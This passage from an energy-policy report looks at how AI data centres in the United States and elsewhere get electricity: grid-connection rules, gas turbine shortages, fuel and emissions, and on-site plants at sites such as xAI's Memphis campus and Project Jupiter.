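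FERC also faulted PJM for not fully counting the demand of users with their own generators when planning how much capacity it needed, as Beveridge & Diamond's *FERC Orders PJM to Create Clear Rules for Co-Located Data Centers* explains. If a site's own plant fails on a hot afternoon, the site may suddenly need power from the grid, so somebody has to hold capacity for it or arrange for it to switch off. In June 2026, FERC accepted some of the terms for the new services and told PJM to revise others, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing* (2026).

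On the same day in June, FERC issued orders to the six regional grid operators under its authority, covering users of 50 megawatts or more. The findings are preliminary: each operator had to justify its existing rules or propose better ones. White & Case list what FERC wants, including:

- studies that take no more than 60 to 90 days;
- disclosure of similar requests that the same customer has made elsewhere;
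- a guaranteed minimum payment towards grid upgrades, even if the data centre never opens;
- services for users who are willing to reduce their demand when the grid is under strain.

For the 1 GW site described above, shorter studies would save about half a year out of four or five. The guaranteed payment may matter more, because it makes duplicate requests expensive and so gives utilities a better idea of what to build, but neither measure would itself increase the supply of transformers.

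FERC did not claim the power to control data centres' connections, which state regulators have traditionally overseen. In October 2026 it rejected most of a PJM plan to cut supply to large users that did not bring matching new generation. FERC said the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026). FERC seems more willing to accept interruptible service that customers choose than cuts that a grid operator imposes on one class of customer.

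In November PJM proposed to study large users and power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). A year is much longer than 60 to 90 days, but separate studies can miss chances to reduce grid upgrades. The Department of Energy had argued that a large user close to a new plant may need fewer upgrades than either would need alone.

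### A cap in Alberta

Alberta dealt with the same problem more bluntly, by temporarily limiting new data-centre connections to 1.2 GW. That is less than a tenth of what developers had requested, and enough for about one site of the size that leading AI companies now want. With a cap, developers know at once how much power is available, and existing customers do not have to rely on a forecast of which projects will be built. But a cap can turn away a developer who has money, land and customers. Ireland's preference for sites beside generating capacity avoids some of this, because a developer who can find or build a power plant still has a way to connect.

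## New gas-fired power plants and their fuel

Most American developers who need new firm capacity choose gas. A gas plant can run at any hour and takes up little land, and the United States produces more gas than it uses. How much of AI's demand new gas plants can meet depends on how fast factories can make the generating equipment, how fast builders can install it and how much gas pipelines can deliver.

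### Types of gas plant

A gas turbine compresses air, burns gas in it and uses the hot exhaust to spin blades that turn a generator. In a simple plant, the exhaust goes up a chimney, carrying away more than half of the fuel's energy. A combined-cycle plant uses the exhaust to boil water, and the steam drives a second turbine. This produces about 50% more electricity from the same gas, but the boiler, steam turbine and cooling equipment take a long time to build.

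Manufacturers design heavy-duty turbines for power stations, and the largest weigh hundreds of tonnes. Aeroderivative turbines are jet engines adapted to drive a generator, and most are small enough to travel by road. Piston engines burn gas in cylinders, much as a lorry's engine burns diesel. A 1 GW site would need at least 50 of them.

| Type | Efficiency | Size of one unit | Cost per kilowatt | Time to build |
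|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined-cycle plant | 50–55% | 400–1,300 MW | about $1,200 | 4–6 years, including planning |
| Heavy-duty turbine alone | 33–38% | 100–400 MW | about $900 | about 18 months after delivery |
| Aeroderivative turbine | 35–40% | 30–100 MW | about $1,400 | about 6 months after delivery |
| Piston engine | 40–45% | 2–20 MW | about $2,200 | usually under a year after delivery |

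The efficiencies, sizes and costs are typical of American plants, and the costs date from shortly before the current boom. The turbine times are from GE Vernova (2026), one of the largest manufacturers, and the combined-cycle time is from Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. Manufacturers advertise more than 60% efficiency for their best combined-cycle plants, partly because their measure of the fuel's energy is about a tenth lower than the one used here.

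The law firm Foley & Lardner cites Wood Mackenzie's finding that gas turbines cost 195% more than in 2019 and are on course to reach $600 per kilowatt by the end of 2027, not counting the rest of the plant. At that price, turbines for a 1 GW plant would cost $600 million, less than 2% of the $40 billion or more that an AI data centre of that size costs.

AI companies can outbid many other buyers, and they will accept a less efficient machine if it arrives sooner. Tobias Hang, head of investor relations at the German manufacturer Siemens Energy, said in June 2026 that speed was "currently more critical than efficiency" (S&P Global, *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand*, 2026).

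Some customers install aeroderivative turbines first and add heavy-duty turbines later, according to Scott Strazik, the chief executive of GE Vernova. If the aeroderivatives ship two years earlier and take six months to install instead of 18, the site gets its first power three years sooner. Until the larger plant opens, the site burns about 40% more gas than that plant would for the same electricity.

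### The turbine shortage

GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Japan's Mitsubishi Heavy Industries have about 66% of the world's capacity to make gas turbines, according to BloombergNEF's *Global Gas Turbine Manufacturing Outlook*. The report counts 26 manufacturers and 44 assembly plants in all, and its figures imply that these plants can make about 67 GW of turbines a year.

World orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, according to the IEA. Javier Cavada, who runs Mitsubishi's power business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, said annual demand had passed 100 GW, compared with an average of 30 GW in the decade before the pandemic. He said in S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026) that delivery takes up to five years. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate three to four years, up from about 18 months.

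AI accounts for only part of the demand for gas turbines. Siemens Energy expects the world to install 110–120 GW a year, 70–80 GW of that for reasons other than AI, such as replacing coal plants in the Middle East. About 20% of GE Vernova's contracted capacity is for data centres. The true share is probably higher, because a utility that buys a turbine to serve a new data centre counts as a traditional customer.

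The companies' order books for mid-2026 show how far ahead they have sold:

| Manufacturer | Firm orders | Orders plus reservations | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 53 GW | 116 GW | 20 GW a year from late 2026, 24 GW in 2028, 30 GW in 2030 |
| Siemens Energy | 69 GW | 90–100 GW expected by September | 6 GW shipped in the latest quarter |
| Mitsubishi | 35 GW (large turbines only) | – | to double by 2028 |

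The Siemens orders and shipments are from *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* (Penrod, 2026), and the Mitsubishi orders are from *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, 2026). Jaffe compares Mitsubishi's orders with 69 GW for Siemens Energy and 116 GW for GE Vernova. Only the GE Vernova figure includes reservations, which are places in the production schedule that customers have paid to hold, and Siemens Energy has more firm orders than GE Vernova.

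At current production rates, Siemens Energy would need almost three years to fill its firm orders, and GE Vernova would need almost six to supply everything under contract. GE Vernova expects that by the end of 2026 it will have sold most of its output through 2030 and more than half of its output for 2031.

### Why manufacturers are cautious

Turbine manufacturers remember how orders collapsed after the American gas boom of 2001 to 2005. BloombergNEF notes that past downturns led to factory closures and bankruptcies. The trade magazine Modern Power Systems describes a further slow decline over the past decade, when most turbine makers promoted renewable energy and hydrogen more than gas. It argues that the AI boom caught them unprepared.

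BloombergNEF expects announced expansions to raise the world's capacity to manufacture gas turbines to 102 GW a year by 2030. If demand fell back to its pre-pandemic average of 30 GW a year, more than two-thirds of that capacity would be idle. Some buyers may already be overestimating what they need. Electrical Contractor's *Meeting the Moment* cites an April Bloomberg report that a third to a half of the American data centres planned for 2026 would probably be delayed or cancelled. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think such headlines are overblown.

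The three largest companies are limiting their risk by adding machinery and shifts to existing factories, which is cheaper than building new ones. GE Vernova is spending about $160 million to raise production from roughly 50 large turbines a year to between 70 and 80, and its customers' down payments cover the expansion. It also expects to need some of the new capacity to make parts for maintenance. Its largest turbines need a major overhaul about every four years if they run continuously, so those that start up around 2030 will need many new parts by the mid-2030s.

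More assembly lines will not raise turbine output if parts are scarce. The blades nearest the flame work in gas hotter than their melting point, so specialist foundries cast each one as a single crystal with internal cooling channels. Jet engine makers want the same blades. BloombergNEF also lists large forgings, special alloys, generators and skilled workers among the industry's concerns, and expects upstream shortages to hold back aeroderivative turbines in particular.

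Smaller manufacturers are providing some relief from the turbine shortage and will supply about a fifth of the new capacity to 2030. South Korea's Doosan Enerbility is more than doubling its output, largely for American customers, and Italy's Ansaldo Energia has returned to the American market (Patel 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*). Piston engines are an alternative to turbines, but Foley & Lardner's *The Great Power Up* describes the supply of these engines as severely constrained too.

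### Are buyers reselling turbines?

In June 2026, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues reported "surging turbine availability" on the secondary market, where companies sell turbines or production slots they no longer need. They had already warned that orders might be reaching a temporary peak. If they are right, a buyer with enough money may not have to wait four years for a turbine.

Turbine prices do not yet show a glut. Turbines ordered from GE Vernova in the first half of 2026 cost over 20% more per kilowatt than those ordered in late 2025, although many of the 2026 buyers had agreed their prices earlier, when they reserved their slots. Four days after the SemiAnalysis report, Siemens Energy said that it saw no slowdown and that customers were still paying extra for fast delivery. Both companies have an interest in reassuring shareholders.

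GE Vernova's forecast suggests that new contracts will slow. The company had 83 GW under contract at the end of 2025 and 116 GW six months later. It also shipped about 6 GW in that time, so it must have signed about 39 GW of new contracts. It expects to have at least 125 GW under contract at the end of 2026, after shipping another 10 GW, which would require only 19 GW of new contracts in the second half of the year.

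An analyst asked Strazik whether 2026 would be the peak year for orders. He replied that the total under contract would keep growing in 2027, which could happen even if new orders fell.

GE Vernova's third-quarter orders rose 96% from a year earlier to $29.3 billion, according to *GE Vernova* (2026), published by the German financial site FinanzNachrichten. That total includes grid equipment and maintenance. Industrial Info Resources was more reserved about the turbine business in its headline, *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders*.

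A slowdown in orders therefore seems likely, but there is little evidence for a large resale market. Resale adds no turbines to the world's supply, though it helps a developer who has a site, a gas supply and a construction company but no turbine. If many owners are selling, some probably lack one of the other three. GE Vernova does not count a reservation as an order until the customer has a firm schedule that covers the pipeline and the builders.

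### New gas plants in the United States

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues found too few American gas plants at an advanced stage of construction for a large increase before 2028.

| Year | New gas capacity |
|---|---|
| 2023–2025 | 4 GW a year |
| 2026 | under 10 GW |
| 2027 | under 10 GW |
| 2028–2035, in Wood Mackenzie's fast-growth scenario | at least 18 GW a year |

The last row is derived from Wood Mackenzie's average of 16.4 GW a year through 2035. If the country adds less than 20 GW in 2026 and 2027 together, it has to average more than 16.4 GW a year after that to match this figure.

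Enough gas plants are being built to make an increase in 2028 plausible. The news site Renewable Energy Industry reports that more than 29 GW of American gas plants were under construction at the start of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier. If under 20 GW of that opens by the end of 2027, at least 9 GW will remain to open in 2028 or later. Developers have proposed another 159 GW, but many of those projects have no turbines.

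S&P Global (2026) reported that gas turbine orders reached 51 GW in 2025, the most since 2000, and attributed this to data centres in the mainland United States. The figure probably covers only the American market, since world orders were about twice as high. It exceeds the gas-fired capacity the country is likely to add in the next three years, so some of the turbines will sit unused until a plant is built or go to another buyer.

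New gas plants will cover only part of the growth in AI's electricity demand over the next two years. SemiAnalysis forecasts 21 GW of new American data centres for 2026, more than twice the new gas capacity.

### How much gas data centres would burn

The gas industry measures its output in billions of cubic feet a day (bcf/d). A billion cubic feet of gas contains about 304 gigawatt-hours of energy, so the daily fuel needs of a 1 GW data centre are:

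- 1 GW × 24 hours = 24 gigawatt-hours of electricity.
- 24 ÷ 0.5 = 48 gigawatt-hours of gas, if the power plant is 50% efficient.
- 48 ÷ 304 = 0.16 billion cubic feet of gas.

A hundred such sites running at full power all year would burn about 16 bcf/d of gas, or about 23 bcf/d with simple turbines at 35% efficiency.

| | Gas, bcf/d | 100 GW of data centres as a share |
|---|---|---|
| US production, summer 2026 | 112 | 14% |
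| US exports of liquefied gas, 2025 | 15 | 105% |
| World gas use | about 400 | 4% |

The production figure is a forecast by the Natural Gas Supply Association, a producers' trade group, in POWER Magazine's *Record Power Burn Expected This Summer*. The export figure is from the EIA's long-term outlook, which Certrec's *Domestic and International Demand Drive Natural Gas Production Growth* reprints.

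The association expected total supply, including imports, to be 4.4 bcf/d higher than in the previous summer. That increase could fuel about 28 GW of data centres. But exporters, factories and other power plants are taking much of it, and the association warned that less gas would go into storage for the winter.

In September 2026, several headlines reported a forecast that data centres would use 15 billion cubic feet of gas per day (bcf/d) by 2035. Tom's Hardware's *US AI data centers projected to become the fifth-largest natural gas consumer* credits the forecast to Bloomberg and says the previous one was 6.9 bcf/d. The forecast probably comes from BloombergNEF, Bloomberg's research arm, which had also raised its forecast of data centres' power demand in 2035 from 106 GW to 194 GW.

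If the 194 GW forecast and the gas forecast both come from BloombergNEF, their agreement shows only that the firm is consistent, although Tom's Hardware treats the first as separate support for the second. The two figures are compatible, since 15 bcf/d of gas burned at 50% efficiency would supply about 94 GW of continuous demand, roughly half of 194 GW. The gas forecast rose by 117% and the power forecast by 83%, so BloombergNEF must also have increased gas's share or assumed less efficient plants.

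The headline says that gas consumption will grow by 15 bcf/d, while the article says that it will reach up to 15 bcf/d. The difference is small because gas plants burned only about 1.6 bcf/d for American data centres in 2025, if they supplied 40% of the 224 TWh that the data centres used.

Other forecasts are lower. PwC's *Adapting natural gas infrastructure to meet AI’s energy demand* forecasts that AI will add 7.6 billion cubic feet per day to gas demand by 2035 in its lowest case, 8.6 in its middle case and 11.5 in its highest. BloombergNEF's forecast more than doubled within months, so no single forecast deserves much weight, but even the largest forecast is only about an eighth of American gas production.

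### Pipelines, exports and prices

Gas has to reach the power plant at sufficient pressure even on the coldest day of the year. Pipeline capacity is limited, and customers with "firm" contracts are served first. Power plants often buy cheaper interruptible service, so they can lose their supply during a cold spell, when homes need gas for heating and the grid needs the plants' electricity. A gas plant without firm pipeline capacity or a store of other fuel therefore can't be counted on for its full rated output.

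A data centre that runs all year needs firm pipeline service, and a large one can use a noticeable share of a pipeline's capacity. The Mountain Valley Pipeline, which runs from West Virginia into Virginia, can carry about 2 bcf/d, enough for 12 or 13 GW of efficient plants. It opened in 2024, more than five years late, partly because of legal challenges. Such delays are one reason developers like Texas, which has many gas fields and pipelines, and where a pipeline that stays inside the state needs no federal approval.

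Data centres also compete with foreign buyers for American gas. Terminals on the American coast cool gas into a liquid, and ships carry this liquefied natural gas (LNG) to Europe and Asia. Invezz's *US gas demand poised to jump 19% by 2030* (2025) reports a forecast by the bank ING that LNG exports and power plants will raise demand for American gas by up to 20 bcf/d by 2030. Supply would have to grow by about 4 bcf/d every year, close to the increase in 2026.

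The EIA expects American gas production to rise by 20% to 40% between 2025 and 2050 in most of its cases, and LNG exports to rise from 15 to more than 30 bcf/d. Production was about 39.3 trillion cubic feet in 2025, according to American Action Forum's *U.S. Natural Gas Market*, or 108 bcf/d. The increase would therefore add 22 to 43 bcf/d, of which exports would take at least 15. At the low end, the remaining 7 bcf/d would not cover BloombergNEF's forecast for data centres unless other customers used less.

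Drillers could probably produce more gas, but at a higher price. *Pay Baby Pay*, by Oil Change International, a group that campaigns against fossil fuels, argues that the country is rapidly using up its cheapest gas. In its analysis, the amount of gas companies can produce for under $2 per thousand cubic feet falls sharply from 2026, and further growth depends on costlier fields such as the Haynesville in Louisiana and Texas. The group wants less drilling, but S&P Global's analysts also expect higher gas prices, driven by demand from data centres.

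AI companies could afford such an increase. At an illustrative gas price of $4 per thousand cubic feet, fuel for 1 GW would cost about $230 million a year. If the price doubled, a company would pay another $230 million a year to run a site that cost at least $40 billion. Fertiliser makers and households that heat with gas would find higher prices much harder to afford.

The war in the Middle East damaged the gas industry in Qatar, which is one of the largest exporters of liquefied natural gas and ships it through the Strait of Hormuz. With less Qatari gas for sale, buyers in Europe and Asia have to bid against each other for cargoes from elsewhere, including the United States.

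American gas prices should rise less than prices overseas, because export terminals can liquefy only a limited amount of gas, whatever foreign buyers offer. Each new terminal weakens that protection by allowing more exports. The IEA says the crisis has added to concern about energy prices and may change which fuels data centres use and where companies build them. A gas-fired data centre in Texas now looks like a safer investment than one in Japan, which imports almost all its gas.

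### Emissions

A combined-cycle plant with 50% efficiency emits about 0.36 kilograms of carbon dioxide for each kilowatt-hour it generates. Supplying a data centre with 1 GW all year would therefore emit about 3.2 million tonnes. Simple turbines at 35% efficiency would emit about 4.5 million tonnes, and a typical coal plant nearly 9 million.

The IEA expects emissions from the world's data centres to double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of emissions from electricity generation. A hundred gigawatts of data centres running entirely on efficient gas plants would emit almost as much, about 320 million tonnes a year.

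The agency's figure depends on how much electricity data centres use and where it comes from. In its highest case for 2035, data centres use 1,637 TWh, and generating all of it in efficient gas plants would emit about 590 million tonnes. That is an upper limit for gas, because some data centres will use solar, wind, hydropower or nuclear power, but coal use in countries that depend on it could raise the total.

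These figures leave out methane, the main component of natural gas, which leaks from wells and pipelines. Over a century, a tonne of methane warms the planet about 30 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide. If, for illustration, 2% of the gas leaked on its way to the plant, the leak would add about a fifth to the plant's warming effect. The real rate varies greatly between gas fields.

Gas plants last for decades, so one that opens in 2032 to supply an AI data centre could still be running in the 2060s, even if the data centre has closed. Local air pollution from gas turbines matters most where they are close to homes, as some at data centres are.

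### Fuel, machines or construction time

Fuel is the least restrictive of the three limits for the United States as a whole. The gas plants due to open in 2026 and 2027 will total less than 20 GW. Even if they ran all year, they would burn about 3 billion cubic feet of gas a day, which is less than the growth in American supply in 2026. But a particular site may have no pipeline with spare capacity, and a developer there could wait longer for gas than for turbines.

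Construction time largely determines how many gas plants can open by 2028. A heavy-duty turbine delivered in December 2026 would start operating around the middle of 2028, so ordering more of them would add little generating capacity in the next two years. Companies can install smaller machines faster, if they can find them.

Turbine delivery is the tightest limit for a company that orders a large turbine now. The company will wait three to five years for the turbine and then need about 18 months on site. Strazik says that turbines shipped in 2030 and 2031 will enter service in 2032 and 2033. That is too late to meet AI demand in 2030, although a company might save a few years by buying another customer's place in the production schedule.

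The wait for turbines should shorten if factories expand as planned and orders slow. Construction companies and skilled workers could then become the main constraint, particularly where several plants and data centres are under construction at once. Strazik says some customers are buying aeroderivatives to gain time while they secure construction companies for the early 2030s. BloombergNEF warns that manufacturers could again have more capacity than they can use if projects are not ready for their turbines.

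## Power plants built at the data centre

A developer who cannot get a grid connection in time can build a power plant on the site. Most such plants burn gas, and many use piston engines or small turbines because large turbines take a long time to arrive. If a power plant on the grid breaks down, hundreds of others can cover for it, but a data centre that relies on its own plant needs spare generators on site. It also needs batteries or similar equipment, because AI computers draw power unevenly.

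### Four arrangements

A meter at the edge of a site records the electricity it takes from the grid, so the industry calls a plant on the site's side "behind the meter". Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, a SemiAnalysis report, distinguish four arrangements:

- Grid supply with backup: the grid supplies the data centre, and generators on the site run only during outages.
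- A local plant alongside the grid: both can supply the data centre.
- An export-only connection: the local plant supplies the data centre and can sell surplus power, but the data centre cannot draw power from the grid.
- Off-grid: the local plant supplies the data centre, and there is no working grid connection.

Data centres with their own power plants can differ greatly in how much backup they need from the grid. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt data centre has a 1,200-megawatt plant. If it can also draw 1,000 megawatts from the grid, it can keep running when the whole plant fails, but the grid must hold 1,000 megawatts of firm capacity for it. If it can draw only 250 megawatts, the grid needs to hold only that much, and the site must cover the other 750 megawatts with its own backup or by cutting demand. In 2026, Texas introduced a category for sites with such limits. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues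 note that it lets a site connect more computers than the local wires could support, but does not shorten the wait for a connection.

A data centre with an export-only connection is still electrically part of the grid, which helps keep its supply steady, whereas an off-grid site has to keep its supply steady by itself.

Some data centres connect to a power plant that already supplies the public, which adds no new generation. In May 2026 Texas regulators approved such an arrangement between a 1,099-megawatt gas plant in Freestone County and a 760-megawatt data centre. Under the arrangements approved by then, the data centre must cut its demand or switch to backup power in an emergency, and the plant must return its full output to the grid within 30 minutes.

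### Temporary and permanent plants

A temporary plant, or "bridge", powers a data centre until the utility connects it to the grid. The generators can then become backup or move elsewhere. One project near Midland, Texas, is due to get 486 megawatts from on-site generation in late 2027 and up to 800 megawatts from the grid as early as 2029, according to EconoTimes' *Vistra, Diamondback and Helix Target 486 MW for West Texas AI Campus* (2026). Other sites will keep their plants as the main supply. Meta, for example, designed its Ohio campus never to connect to PJM's grid.

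A temporary plant can often run with less spare equipment. Pandey, Ontiveros and Patel (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, point out that faulty chips already interrupt large training runs frequently, so a few more interruptions do limited harm. Once the grid connection arrives, the turbines can also replace the diesel generators the site would otherwise have bought.

### Spare capacity for a 1 GW site

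A gas turbine is available for 85% to 95% of the year, and repairs and maintenance take up the rest. Spencer and Singh calculate that an isolated 1 GW data centre therefore needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines, or more, to be about as reliable as a grid. The IEA's finding that developers must build 30% to 70% more capacity than the site needs comes from this calculation.

A simple model gives similar results. Twenty turbines of 50 megawatts add up to 1 GW, but if each is available 95% of the time, all twenty are available together only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). With spare turbines, the share of the time in which enough are working is:

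share = Σ C(n, k) × aᵏ × (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from m to n

Here n is the number of turbines on the site, m is the number needed for 1 GW, a is the availability of each one, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k turbines from n. The American grid has been available about 99.93% of the time on average, which means roughly six hours of outages a year. To match that, the site needs:

| Turbine size | Availability | Turbines needed | Total capacity |
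|---|---|---|---|
| 50 MW | 95% | 26 | 1.3 GW |
| 50 MW | 85% | 32 | 1.6 GW |
| 200 MW | 95% | 8 | 1.6 GW |
| 200 MW | 85% | 11 | 2.2 GW |

A plant with many small generators needs less spare capacity because each failure removes less power. This is one reason developers buy hundreds of engines instead of a few large turbines, even though large turbines in a combined-cycle plant burn less gas per unit of electricity.

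The model assumes that turbines fail independently, but a broken pipeline can stop all of them at once, however many spares there are. Some sites therefore also store liquid fuel or install diesel generators. On the other hand, operators can reduce the number of spares they need by scheduling maintenance when demand is low.

Data-centre owners traditionally wanted power 99.999% of the time, or all but about five minutes a year. AI companies now accept less. Many of Meta's AI data centres aim for only 99% and have no backup generators, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. At 99%, 24 of the more reliable small turbines, totalling 1.2 GW, would be enough. A company that tolerates interruptions can therefore build much closer to the IEA's lower figure, or even below it.

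### Load swings and batteries

The chips in a training run calculate together and then slow down together while they exchange results, so their power demand rises and falls abruptly. Spencer and Singh cite a data-centre block whose load rose from 6 to 30 megawatts in a quarter of a second. A typical aeroderivative turbine can raise its output by about half its capacity per minute, so a 30-megawatt turbine would need more than a minute and a half to make the same increase.

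Suppose demand at the 1 GW site jumps from 500 megawatts to the full 1,000 at once. This is a severe case, since all the chips would have to move together. A 1.3 GW plant could raise its output by about 650 megawatts a minute, so it would take 46 seconds to catch up. The shortfall would start at 500 megawatts and shrink to zero:

½ × 500 MW × 46 seconds = 3.2 megawatt-hours

A battery could easily cover this. One that can supply 500 megawatts for four hours holds 2,000 megawatt-hours, over 600 times the energy needed. To handle load swings, a battery must deliver or absorb energy quickly, but it doesn't need to store much. Liberty Energy, which builds on-site plants, said in July 2026 that its data-centre customers' batteries had on average half the power capacity of their gas plants. At that ratio, the batteries here would have a capacity of 650 megawatts.

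At xAI's first Memphis site, Colossus 1, demand fluctuated by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second. Such fluctuations can twist a turbine's shaft back and forth and wear it out. xAI installed 150 megawatts of Tesla batteries to smooth the demand. Operators can also do this with software, but it may waste electricity by running unneeded calculations on idle chips.

Batteries at an isolated site may not supply enough current to trip the circuit breakers in a short circuit. A turbine or engine can deliver a surge of five to ten times its normal current, which trips the breakers, but a battery's electronics limit its current to about 1.2 to 2 times normal. Some sites therefore add synchronous condensers, which are spinning machines that can supply the surge, or flywheels, which store energy for a few seconds.

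### Air permits

Burning gas in air produces nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help to form smog. American regulators judge a plant by its "potential to emit", the amount it would release if it ran at full power all year. A plant of simple gas turbines that could emit 250 US tons of a pollutant faces a full federal review, with computer modelling, public comment and strict pollution controls. A plant below that threshold may need only a simpler state permit. The threshold is lower where the air is already polluted, such as 25 tons of nitrogen oxides in Dallas and Houston.

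AI sites can easily exceed these limits. Holbrook and colleagues use an illustrative rate of 0.1 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour for a plant with pollution controls. At that rate, a plant reaches 250 tons at 259 megawatts. The 1.3 GW plant above would have the potential to emit about 1,250 tons, a figure that includes the nearly one quarter of its capacity that is spare. Developers can lower the figure by accepting a binding limit on hours or fuel, provided the regulator considers the limit enforceable.

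### xAI in Memphis and Southaven

xAI's Colossus 1 is the best-known example of a temporary plant. The company installed more than 400 megawatts of gas turbines in 2024 and 2025, then reduced them when a 150-megawatt grid connection came into service. The plant did what a bridge is supposed to do, though the grid connection was much smaller than the turbines it partly replaced.

The Colossus 2 data centre is in Memphis, Tennessee, a few hundred metres from Mississippi, and the company put its power plant across the state border in Southaven. Mississippi allowed the turbines to run for up to 12 months without an air permit because they were on trailers and counted as temporary. In March 2026 the state's permit board unanimously approved a permanent plant of 41 turbines with a total capacity of 1.2 GW.

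The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued in April 2026 over pollution from 27 turbines that ran between August and December 2025. *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims* (Jones, 2026) reports that the NAACP alleges xAI needed permits before building and running the turbines and should have installed the best available pollution controls. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, calls such suits "often a last resort" for communities when regulators do not act (*Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court*, 2026).

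The US Justice Department tried to have the suit dismissed. Judge Debra Brown rejected that attempt on 19 October, and the department then filed a claim against the NAACP (Moltzen, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, 2026). On 30 October she also refused xAI's request to dismiss the case. She found that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air-quality plan (Bot Mutiny, *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*, 2026), but did not decide whether xAI had broken the law.

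The Southaven plant is supplying Colossus 2. Whatever the final verdict, other developers now have less reason to expect that putting a turbine on a trailer will exempt it from permits. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency also confirmed that all but very small turbines must meet a federal emission standard. Portable piston engines can still be exempt if they stay at a site for less than a year.

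### OpenAI's engines in Shackelford County

Vantage Data Centers is building a much larger off-grid campus, Stargate Frontier, for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas. The energy company VoltaGrid is to power it with piston engines. VoltaGrid's first air permit covered 210 engines with 709 megawatts of capacity. In November 2026, after a two-month pause in such approvals, Texas replaced it with a permit for 620 engines and 2,582 megawatts (Thomas 2026, *Texas Clears the Way*).

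The plant's capacity would exceed the campus's 1.4 GW of computing by 84%, but most of the excess would go to cooling and electrical losses. Pandey and colleagues estimated that on the hottest days the whole site would need 1.4 to 1.5 times the power of its computers, or about 2 GW. At the time, VoltaGrid planned 2.3 GW of engines, which would have left a reserve of 10% to 17%. If it installs everything in the new permit, the reserve will be 23% to 32%, close to the bottom of the IEA's range.

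Pandey and colleagues calculate that a plant with 500 engines would need more than 2,000 minor services a year, or about 40 a week. But shutting down one engine for service would hardly reduce the plant's total output.

Holbrook and colleagues wrote in September that the site would start operating "imminently". In late November Thomas said construction was well under way, but there was no confirmation that the engines were supplying the data centre. The first permit would have allowed some of the engines to run before the second permit arrived. Later projects in the state could face political delays, as Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect, said during her campaign that she would pause data-centre permits until new safeguards were in place.

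### Fuel cells and Project Jupiter

Permit problems can force a developer to change its whole plan for powering a data centre, as happened with Project Jupiter, a data centre for Oracle and OpenAI in Santa Teresa, New Mexico. In November 2025 the developers applied to build two gas plants and asked for limits that would keep each just below 250 tons of nitrogen oxides. One plant could emit 521 tons, and they proposed capping it at 248.9. State officials replied that limits so close to 250 tons were not practically enforceable. The developers lowered both caps to 245 tons, but after about 7,155 public comments the state decided to hold a hearing. In April 2026 the developers withdrew the applications and switched to 2.45 GW of fuel cells.

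A fuel cell makes electricity from gas without burning it. In the type made by Bloom Energy, the main supplier, oxygen from the air picks up an electric charge, passes through a ceramic layer and combines with hydrogen from the gas. The process produces electricity, water and carbon dioxide. Because the gas isn't burned, the cell emits very little nitrogen oxide. Jupiter's developers estimated about 37 tons a year, 92% less than the two gas plants would have emitted under their caps.

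Fuel cells' lower pollution can make a permit much easier to get. Texas approved a proposed 560-megawatt fuel-cell plant in 26 days, for a fee of $900. Installation takes only weeks and doesn't require boilermakers or pipe welders, who are scarce on other projects. The cells are about as efficient as a combined-cycle plant.

Fuel cells cost $3,000 to $4,000 per kilowatt, compared with $1,700 to $2,000 for engines or aeroderivative turbines, and their stacks of cells last only five or six years. Fuel cells are also unproven at this size. At the end of 2025 the largest operating plants had capacities of tens of megawatts, and Jupiter alone would need more than Bloom's planned annual output of 2 gigawatts. To handle load swings, Bloom pairs its cells with supercapacitors, which release stored energy almost instantly. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that Jupiter would need about 1.6 gigawatts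 of supercapacitors, while the largest existing installation has 58 megawatts.

The new design has not ended the dispute. D'Ammassa's *Project Jupiter air permit hearing set for October in Sunland Park* (2026) reports that Jupiter would still emit up to 10.1 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. That is about three times as much as an efficient 1 GW gas plant emits. New Mexico's Supreme Court halted the permit process in August and let it resume in September, according to KSFR's *New Mexico Supreme Court rejects 2 Project Jupiter challenges* (2026). In October, Searchlight New Mexico's *Environment Department emails raise questions about Project Jupiter emissions* (2026) reported that state staff had noticed that some estimates of pollutant concentrations had doubled.

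In early November the developers joined the state in asking to delay the public hearing. The finished buildings still had no power (Gentin, 2026, *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter*). A permit would not have brought power immediately, because the site also lacks a gas supply. The pipeline was due in August 2026, but the pipeline company now promises it for February 2027. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May and full supply in mid-2028.

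### How much on-site power will there be?

Estimates of on-site power range from 3 GW to 75 GW, largely because they count different things:

| Source | What it counts | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | Equipment on firm order for AI sites, September 2026 | 75 GW |
| Thomas | On-site gas plants with permits, Texas, November 2026 | about 26 GW |
| Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues | Data centres with on-site power, United States, 2028 | over 40 GW |
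| Spencer and Singh | On-site gas plants installed, world, 2030 | 15–27 GW |
| Spencer and Singh | Data-centre demand that those plants can serve | 9–20 GW |
| Holbrook and colleagues | Computing load served, United States, end of 2026 | about 3 GW |

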